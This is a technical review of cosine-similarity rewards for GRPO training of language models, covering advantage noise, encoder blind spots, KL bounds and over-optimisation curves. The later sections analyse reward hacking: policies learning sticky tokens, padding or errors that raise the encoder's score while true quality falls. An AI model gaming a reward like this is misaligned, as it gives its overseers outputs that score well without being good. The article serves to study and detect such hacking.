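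The threshold is useful here because nearly any clause about a person may have some similarity to a clue. With a threshold of 0.5, a best match of 0.45 scores zero and one of 0.75 scores half a point. A long explanation therefore can't get a little credit for every clue it misses. But adding a clause can never lower a clue's best match, so this part of the reward doesn't discourage the model from listing many possible clues.

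The full method also penalises claims about sights or sounds that don't depend on the video or audio. Together, the two parts raised the share of human-annotated clues that the model mentioned from 58.0% to 70.4%. One model trained with a language-model judge mentioned 54.9% of the clues, and another mentioned 80.2%. The second scored 48.4% on questions about missing video, compared with 76.4% for Han and colleagues' model, so mentioning more clues didn't make its explanations more reliable. The models differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reward.

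### Tiny differences, full-sized updates

The invariance that makes rescaling pointless also makes GRPO sensitive to noise. Suppose an encoder's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the real differences within a group have a standard deviation of 0.10, errors make up about 4% of the variance in the scores. If the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.01, errors make up 80%. GRPO gives both groups advantages of the same overall size, even though the ranking in the second group is mostly due to chance.

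*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on gradient noise that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. Halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples this bound if all else is equal.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts rewards of 0 or 1 much less. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.50. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this range to show that the division changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51. They trained models to recommend films, using requests that several people had answered. If the reward is the share of people who named a film, a film named by one person out of 40 can produce the same advantage as one named by all 40. One of their runs with this reward became unstable, but a different model trained normally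 with added length controls, so they describe the problem as a worst case.

Cosines have no such lower limit on their spread. One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, a variant that *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes under the name Dr. GRPO. In the encoder example, the first group's update would then be about 4.6 times larger than the second's. Multiplying a cosine by 4 would also matter again, because it would make every update four times as large before clipping.

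In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this change on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a preference reward model. Removing the division raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6% and its creative writing score from 61.1 to 68.1. The division made little difference in mathematics, where rewards were correct-or-incorrect. These results fit the explanation that the division amplifies noise in continuous rewards, but the researchers didn't measure the noise or use a sentence encoder.

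However, the smallest of the film recommenders trained with fractional rewards did better with the division. Removing it also gives the most weight to prompts whose outputs differ most, and those differences may come from something irrelevant, such as length. A more targeted option is to skip groups whose cosines differ by less than the encoder's typical error, which researchers could estimate by scoring several paraphrases of the same answer.

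Using ranks instead of scores, as in *GOPO* (2026), wouldn't solve this problem. With a preference reward model, GOPO produced better results than GRPO, but ranks discard even the relative distances within a group, so an output that leads by 0.001 counts as much as one that leads by 0.1.

### Training the encoder on quality ratings

PrefBERT changes how answers are ranked because it was trained on human grades and can score a clear answer above a clumsy one with the same content. Rescaling the grades from 1–5 to 0–1 is convenient for training PrefBERT, but the choice of range would not affect GRPO.

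Li and colleagues trained their policies on about 29,500 prompts from three sources: questions that Reddit users wanted explained simply, general instructions, and requests for longer texts. They used GPT-4 to grade answers, and four of the researchers also graded answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | GPT-4's grade | Human grade | Graded 4 or 5 by people | Words per answer |
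|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 37.8% | 194 |
| Supervised | 2.59 | 1.93 | 13.4% | 146 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 3.31 | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51.0% | 258 |
| Preference reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 31.7% | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the preference reward model's policy as highly as PrefBERT's, but human graders rated it far lower because its answers were too long. Its answers had reached the 1,024-token limit by step 60 of training. GPT-4 also rated the model as worse after training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore, whereas people rated it as slightly better. The case against rewarding closeness to a reference is therefore weaker than GPT-4's grades suggest.

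PrefBERT's average lead over ROUGE-L was only 0.05 points, although its lead in high grades was clearer. The printed results also contain an error, since PrefBERT's average grade of 3.36 is lower than its grade on each of the three datasets, which range from 3.5 to 3.6. If the separate grades are correct, PrefBERT's average lead was larger.

Formatting may have influenced the graders. PrefBERT's policy used formatting such as lists and headings in 81% of its answers, up from 29% before training, and the graders often described such answers as more readable. The frequent formatting could also have helped them guess which model they were grading.

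Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L and BERTScore may have given too weak a signal, because the rewards rose by only 0.05 and 0.25 during training. They also criticise both scores for giving good and bad answers similar values. But GRPO enlarges small differences, so similar values wouldn't matter if the better answer reliably scored higher. More likely, the two scores often ranked answers wrongly and PrefBERT ranked them better.

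### Language-model judges and rubrics

A language model can judge outputs in more detail than an encoder that returns a single cosine score. *Regulating Anatomy-Aware Rewards via Trajectory-Integral Feedback for Volumetric Computed Tomography Analysis* (2026) compares ROUGE and a language model as rewards for writing reports on CT scans. The table shows F1 scores for four training algorithms.

| Algorithm | ROUGE reward | Language-model reward |
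|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.74 | 32.73 |
| RLOO | 29.01 | 35.20 |
| ReMAX | 28.92 | 31.71 |
| Reinforce++ | 32.56 | 31.16 |

The language model judge did better with three of the four algorithms. Its largest lead was with RLOO, the "leave one out" method, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That division may amplify noise in the judge's scores, which would explain the result, but one set of results can't establish this. The comparison didn't include a sentence encoder, so it doesn't contradict the Italian study, where similarity beat both ROUGE-L and a judge.

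Rubrics split the judgment into separate questions. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes that a reward for GRPO should differ whenever answers differ in quality, rise with quality, keep partial credit and account for the number of criteria. Cosine similarity almost always differs between answers of different quality, but it may not rise with quality. A factor that depends only on the number of criteria is the same for the whole group, so it cancels if the rubric is the only reward.

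The heart study's judge answers a separate query for each criterion. With ten criteria and eight outputs, one prompt would require 80 queries, compared with eight passes through an encoder. The judge in *Rubric Dropout* avoids most of these queries by grading all the criteria in one query. A rubric can check for a specific warning or dose that may barely change the cosine similarity, but someone has to write or check the criteria. None of these studies compares a rubric with a sentence encoder on the same task, so it's unclear when a rubric is worth the extra computation and effort.

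### When quality ratings are worth collecting

An encoder can look reliable on standard similarity tests and still be a poor reward for GRPO. Those tests compare sentence pairs about many different subjects, while in GRPO the encoder must rank several answers to the same prompt, which are often much harder to tell apart.

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) includes a check closer to this situation. The researchers sampled 64 solutions to each of 60 competition mathematics problems, then chose pairs with especially high or low cosines. A language model judged whether each pair used the same approach, and its judgment matched the cosine in 83.9% of cases. But it judged that 22.8% of the high-cosine pairs used different approaches. Pairs with intermediate cosines would probably be harder to classify, and GRPO assigns advantages to those too.

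A practical test is to sample several answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the starting policy and have people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the encoder usually agrees with them, there is little reason to collect thousands of ratings. Agreement is most likely when outputs are short and the input largely determines their content. If the encoder fails because it handles the language or subject poorly, adapting it on matching pairs, as the Tibetan researchers did, costs less than collecting ratings.

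Ratings are more useful for long answers, where several responses can cover the same content but differ in clarity or length. They also make sense when supervised training on the references makes the model worse, as it did in the PrefBERT experiments. PrefBERT needed 19,000 rated examples, but it was reused across three kinds of prompt. It would be sensible to repeat the small human comparison before relying on such a scorer for a new task, because ratings from one kind of answer may not apply to another.

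## What similarity scores miss and how far training can exploit it

Standard similarity benchmarks rarely test whether an encoder can distinguish texts that differ by a single word. Several recent studies do, by making small edits that change a sentence's meaning and checking whether current encoders detect the difference.

### Small edits that change the meaning

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) makes such edits automatically. It turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part of the graph and generates a new sentence from it. It keeps the new sentence only if a separate model confidently classes it as contradicting the original. An encoder fails if it places the altered sentence at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase.

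The table shows how often this happened across the encoders they tested. The examples apply each edit to "The council rejected the plan".

| Edit | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | The council accepted the plan | 31.0% |
| Negation | The council did not reject the plan | 29.2% |
| Swapped roles | The plan rejected the council | 20.8% |
| Missing detail | The council rejected | 10.3% |
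| Broader term | The group rejected the plan | 8.7% |

Failures were much more common when the true paraphrase used different words from the original. One original sentence in the data is "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it". The altered version only adds "don't", while the paraphrase, "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it", replaces most of the sentence. The encoder all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.92 on a combined accuracy measure when paraphrases stayed close to the original wording and 0.56 when they did not. The best encoder fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

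*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examines software checks that accept a rewritten text if its cosine similarity to the original is high enough, and tries to separate the effect of wording from that of meaning. One check in actual use missed all 56 changes of meaning. It gave a score of 0.96 to two instructions that differed only in whether to "withhold" or "administer" a study drug when a participant reports chest tightness.

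People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by changing most of the words. With such natural edits, the reversal moved the vector less than the paraphrase did in all 180 comparisons. Frias then wrote reversals and paraphrases that had the same number of words in common with the original. On these, the two best encoders scored a paraphrase above a reversal in roughly 79% to 90% of pairings, compared with 50% by chance. The encoder in the audited check stayed near chance.

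Good encoders do lower the score when the meaning is reversed, but a change of wording can lower it more. The evidence is thin, with ten pairs of each kind and one annotator, but it agrees with the larger test by Li and colleagues. This matters for training because the candidates that a policy samples can differ in wording as well as meaning. A candidate that states the wrong vote in the reference's words can score higher than one that states the right vote in different words.

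The audited encoder handled weakened obligations even worse than negation. When Frias changed "must" to "should", the encoder scored every weakened instruction in one of the two test sets above every faithful rewrite. Using such an encoder as the reward would do little to teach a policy to preserve the difference between a requirement and a suggestion.

### Numbers, names and word order

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The right answer had the higher cosine similarity 54% of the time, while guessing would get 50%. The two encoders from the RLSR experiments did no better on whole numbers up to 999, where all-MiniLM-L6-v2 got 50.6% right and Qwen3-Embedding-8B got 53.7%. On single-digit percentages, Qwen3-Embedding-8B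 got 69.9% right.

Here the encoder must work out that 20 is more than 15, which is harder than what it has to do as a reward. A reward compares the candidate with a reference that states the number itself, and a candidate that copies the whole reference always gets the highest cosine similarity.

In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) ran a test closer to the training situation, comparing measurements with one another across 24 encoders. Both encoders they examined most closely rated "2.5 meters" as more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the first two look alike as strings. Given one measurement and two others to compare with it, the encoders rated the physically nearer one as more similar in 68% of cases on average. The newest and largest models had no clear advantage.

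Partial credit is therefore unreliable for numbers. If the reference says 2.5 and the policy can't yet produce that figure, the reward may push it towards 7.5 instead of 3. Opitz and Michail also fitted a regression that could give more weight to the dimensions that carried numerical information. It raised the average rank correlation with true distances only from 0.33 to 0.36, so a simple trained layer on top of the encoder probably wouldn't solve the problem.

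Neither Deng and colleagues nor Opitz and Michail replaced one name with another. The role swaps in the first table are related, but they keep every name and change who did what, so they don't show what happens when a report names the wrong person. An encoder may also be more sensitive to famous names than to obscure ones, which would need a separate test.

Encoders that average fixed word vectors can't detect word order, as SimiLe showed. Networks that compute each word's vector from its context retain some information about order. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026), shuffling blocks of eight words left BERT's vector at a cosine of 0.89 with the original, and shuffling every word left it at 0.72. T5 gave similar results. These networks were not trained to compare sentences, and a cosine of 0.72 is hard to interpret without knowing the cosine between unrelated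 texts. Still, the gradual decline suggests that moving one phrase to the wrong place lowers the similarity score only slightly.

The evidence on fluency is only indirect. Two people judged many of the altered sentences from Li and colleagues to be less fluent than the originals (42% and 45% in the set with freely worded paraphrases), yet encoders often gave the altered sentences higher similarity scores than the paraphrases. This is consistent with the captions that became ungrammatical in training with CLIP as the reward.

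### Cosines in a narrow range

The same cosine can mean very different things in different encoders. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs. People rated 24.5% of these pairs at 0.8 or higher on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the encoders.

| Encoder | Rank correlation with people | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 |
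|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% |

The average human rating of pairs with a cosine near 0.8 ranged from 0.19 to 0.76, depending on the encoder. e5-base gave most pairs a high cosine but still ranked them best, so a narrow range of cosines doesn't mean an encoder is poor. Tacheny fitted increasing curves that translate each encoder's cosines into human ratings. The curves make the cosines easier to interpret but can't correct a wrong ranking.

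Replacing the cosine with another formula doesn't help much either. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders. Other measures beat the cosine by about 0.05 in rank correlation when a few embedding dimensions held most of the variance, as in many language models not trained to compare texts. For most encoders that were trained to compare texts, no measure beat the cosine by a useful margin.

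The range of an encoder's scores matters when the objective includes a KL penalty. If one encoder spreads a policy's outputs over cosines from 0.2 to 1.0 and another from 0.8 to 1.0, the same penalty is four times as strong relative to the second reward as relative to the first. A penalty tuned with one encoder may be far too weak or too strong with another, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards first.

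### Tokens that distort any comparison

Some tokens change a sentence's similarity score almost regardless of the rest of the sentence. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 868 of these *sticky tokens* in 40 encoders. In one version of the Sentence-T5 encoder, adding "lucrarea" to a sentence several times pulled its cosine with any other sentence towards 0.8, about the average similarity between that encoder's token vectors. An ordinary word such as "and" had much less effect.

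Many sticky tokens are unused vocabulary entries or fragments of foreign words, which a policy would hardly ever write. Others are normal words, such as "gambia", one of the 21 sticky tokens that Chen and colleagues found in all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

A sticky token raises low scores and lowers high ones. If it pulls scores towards 0.80, adding it increases the reward for a policy whose outputs average 0.60 and reduces it for one whose outputs already average 0.90. Weak policies should therefore be most likely to learn to add the token, while their outputs without it still score badly.

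It also requires an encoder whose vectors lie close together. The limit derived earlier for universal translations implies that one fixed vector can average a cosine of 0.80 with the references only if the references average a cosine of at least 0.64 with one another. Chen and colleagues did not train a generator, so it is unknown how often a policy would find such tokens.

### Why training finds the errors

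Answers to one prompt can differ so little in quality that, as explained for GRPO, errors make up most of the variance in their scores. To see how this affects the highest scorers, write the score as $r = q + e$, where $q$ is the true quality and $e$ is the encoder's error, and suppose the two are independent and normally distributed. The expected error of an output with score $r$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(r - \bar r)$$

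if errors average zero. Errors contribute as much to a high scorer's lead as they do to the variance of the scores.

If an encoder's scores correlate with quality at 0.85 on a benchmark, quality accounts for 0.85², or 72%, of the variance in its scores. If the answers to one prompt vary only a fifth as much in quality, while the errors stay the same size, quality accounts for only 9% of the variance, the correlation falls to 0.31, and 91% of the top-scoring answer's lead is error. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because answers to the same prompt share some errors, which cancel when the answers are compared.

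Training also changes which outputs the encoder scores. If a certain ending mistakenly raises the score, training makes outputs with that ending more likely, so the next batch contains more of them and the next update reinforces the ending again. An error that affects one output in a thousand hardly lowers a benchmark correlation, but after enough updates it can affect most outputs. Human-written test pairs can't reveal the error if no person would write such an output.

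*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measured this selection using a verifier that accepts or rejects answers, rather than an encoder. Over a GRPO run of only 320 sampled answers, the acceptance rate on test problems rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. About 39% of the starting policy's answers were wrong but accepted, so training had many such errors to reinforce. An encoder's worst errors may be much rarer at the start and take longer to become common.

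### How far a KL penalty lets the policy move

The KL penalty limits this process, and for an idealised version of training one can calculate by how much. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy's distribution over whole outputs for one input, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) starts by defining the distribution that turns out to be the best one:

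$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The formula is much older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats $\pi_0$ as a prior belief about good outputs, which the reward updates.

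If $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward, every term in $Z$ is at least $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$, and since the probabilities $\pi_0(y)$ sum to 1, $Z \ge e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$. Therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \le e^{(r(y)-r_{\min})/\beta}$$

Suppose the cosines for one input span 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, no output can become more than $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as it was at the start. With DeepSeekMath's $\beta$ of 0.04, the factor is about 22,000. With the 0.001 used in RLSR, it is $e^{400}$, or more than $10^{173}$, which is no practical limit.

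Even a factor of 55 can be too much if the fault is already common. If 1% of the starting outputs contain a fault that raises their cosine 0.4 above that of all the others, the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ contains it 36% of the time. The same penalty easily keeps an output rare if it starts with a probability of one in a trillion. But with $\beta = 0.001$, that output would get more than half of the probability if it scored just 0.028 higher than every other output.

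GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If that deviation stayed at 0.05, dividing by it would have the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 0.05, and the limit for $\beta = 0.1$ would rise from 55 to $e^{80}$. This is only a rough guide because the deviation changes during training.

### The optimum and actual training

All of this describes where ideal training would end, and a finite run can end elsewhere. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO only approximate this objective. A policy also learns only from outputs it samples. One pass through RLSR's data yields 800,000 answers, so an answer with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly never appear, whatever its reward.

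A short run with a small learning rate can therefore keep the policy close to its starting point without any penalty. This may be why RLSR could train stably with a $\beta$ of 0.001. The risk is that a policy can reach a very unlikely output in stages. For example, if a few words of the hotel review that BLEURT overrated already increase the reward, the policy doesn't need to sample the whole review at once. Each stage makes the next one more likely, and a $\beta$ this small does almost nothing to prevent it.

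### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. A second reward model, the proxy, learned from the gold model's preferences, and they optimised outputs against the proxy. The gold reward rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

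$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The gain is back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, when the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If $a/b$ is 3, the peak comes at a divergence of 55 and the whole gain is gone at 403.

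*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The data are therefore stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that it follows this exact formula.

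Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They assume that the quality of possible outputs is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, its average quality can rise by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. The best choice of $t$ turns this into

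$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

By a similar argument, the number of comparisons $M$ limits the gain, which grows roughly like $\sqrt{\min(K, \log M)}$. Once $K$ exceeds what the data can support, increasing it further brings no real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Extra data raise this limit slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

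Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy without label noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ explained nearly the same share of the variation in the peak gold reward (99.2% and 99.0%). They either picked the best of up to 8,192 outputs from the starting model or reweighted those outputs with the formula for $\pi^*$, without training any policies. Picking the best of 8,192 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8 and can't produce the strange text that a policy may learn over thousands of updates.

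### The reference as anchor and ceiling

The optimum and its bound apply to any fixed reward, including a frozen encoder's cosine. The limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ also applies to the extent that quality is normally distributed, because its derivation doesn't assume where the reward comes from. The limit based on $M$ does not apply, because a similarity encoder is not trained on comparisons of output quality. The values of $a$ and $b$ were fitted to preference models, so they can't predict when a policy trained on a cosine will peak.

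The larger difference is that a similarity reward has a known output with the highest possible score, the human-written reference. A preference model has no known best output, and its highest score may go to nonsense. A cosine can't exceed 1, and the reference reaches that value, so it remains among the best-scoring outputs however small $\beta$ becomes, along with any text whose vector points in the same direction. Each input also has its own reference, which makes repeating one stock answer a much less effective way to raise the reward. The reference therefore constrains the content, but not the grammar or the details that the encoder misses.

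The reward also limits how good the answers can get, because a copy of the reference scores highest. Suppose the reference contains a mistake, and an answer that corrects it has a cosine of 0.85 with the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy lowers the odds of the corrected answer against a copy of the reference by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. With $\beta = 0.001$, the factor is $e^{150}$. A weaker penalty therefore gives the policy more freedom to exploit the encoder and less reason to keep good answers that differ from the reference.

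A single reference can also favour compromises. The policy writes without access to the reference, so it has to do well against all the answers a person might have given. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be the reference and have a cosine of 0.50 with each other. Writing either one scores 0.75 on average, while an output whose vector lies halfway between them scores 0.87 whichever is the reference. If the prompt asks for a plan for a week in Lisbon, the compromise could be a plan that mentions both museums and beaches but commits to neither. Scoring against several references and counting only the best match would remove this advantage, since either answer would then score 1.

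### Checks that would reveal the failure

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calls a reward *hackable* if one policy has a higher reward but lower true quality than another. One can check for this by looking for such a pair among the saved checkpoints of a single run.

Checking whether quality has peaked requires a measure of quality that training does not use. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, computes and logs such a measure for every output during GRPO but gives it zero weight in the update. Plotting a measure like this against the KL divergence from the initial model, as Gao and colleagues did, shows any peak. Comparing runs by the number of updates can mislead, because one run may have moved much further from the initial model than another after the same number of updates.

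A second encoder is a poor choice for this measure. Opitz and Michail found the same dependence on surface strings in all 24 models, so two encoders could easily make the same mistake about a wrong number. A program that extracts numbers, dates and names and compares them with the reference is crude, but it makes different mistakes from an encoder. For negation, a model trained to detect contradictions may help, although the one Frias tried scored 0.83 on one test set and near chance on another.

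Researchers can also edit the policy's own outputs by negating a sentence, swapping two roles or changing a number, then count how often the cosine does not fall. They should include correct rewordings with both high and low word overlap, since Frias found that a careless choice of examples can make an encoder look much worse than it is. To find padding and sticky tokens, they can delete a phrase that adds nothing. If the deletion lowers the score across many outputs, the policy is probably earning reward from that phrase.

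These edits and the human comparisons should be repeated on later checkpoints, because an encoder that ranks the starting policy's outputs well may fail on those from the end of training. With 200 blind comparisons between a checkpoint and the starting model, the preference rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall from 50% to 40%. If people stop preferring newer checkpoints while the cosine keeps rising, training should return to the last checkpoint they preferred.
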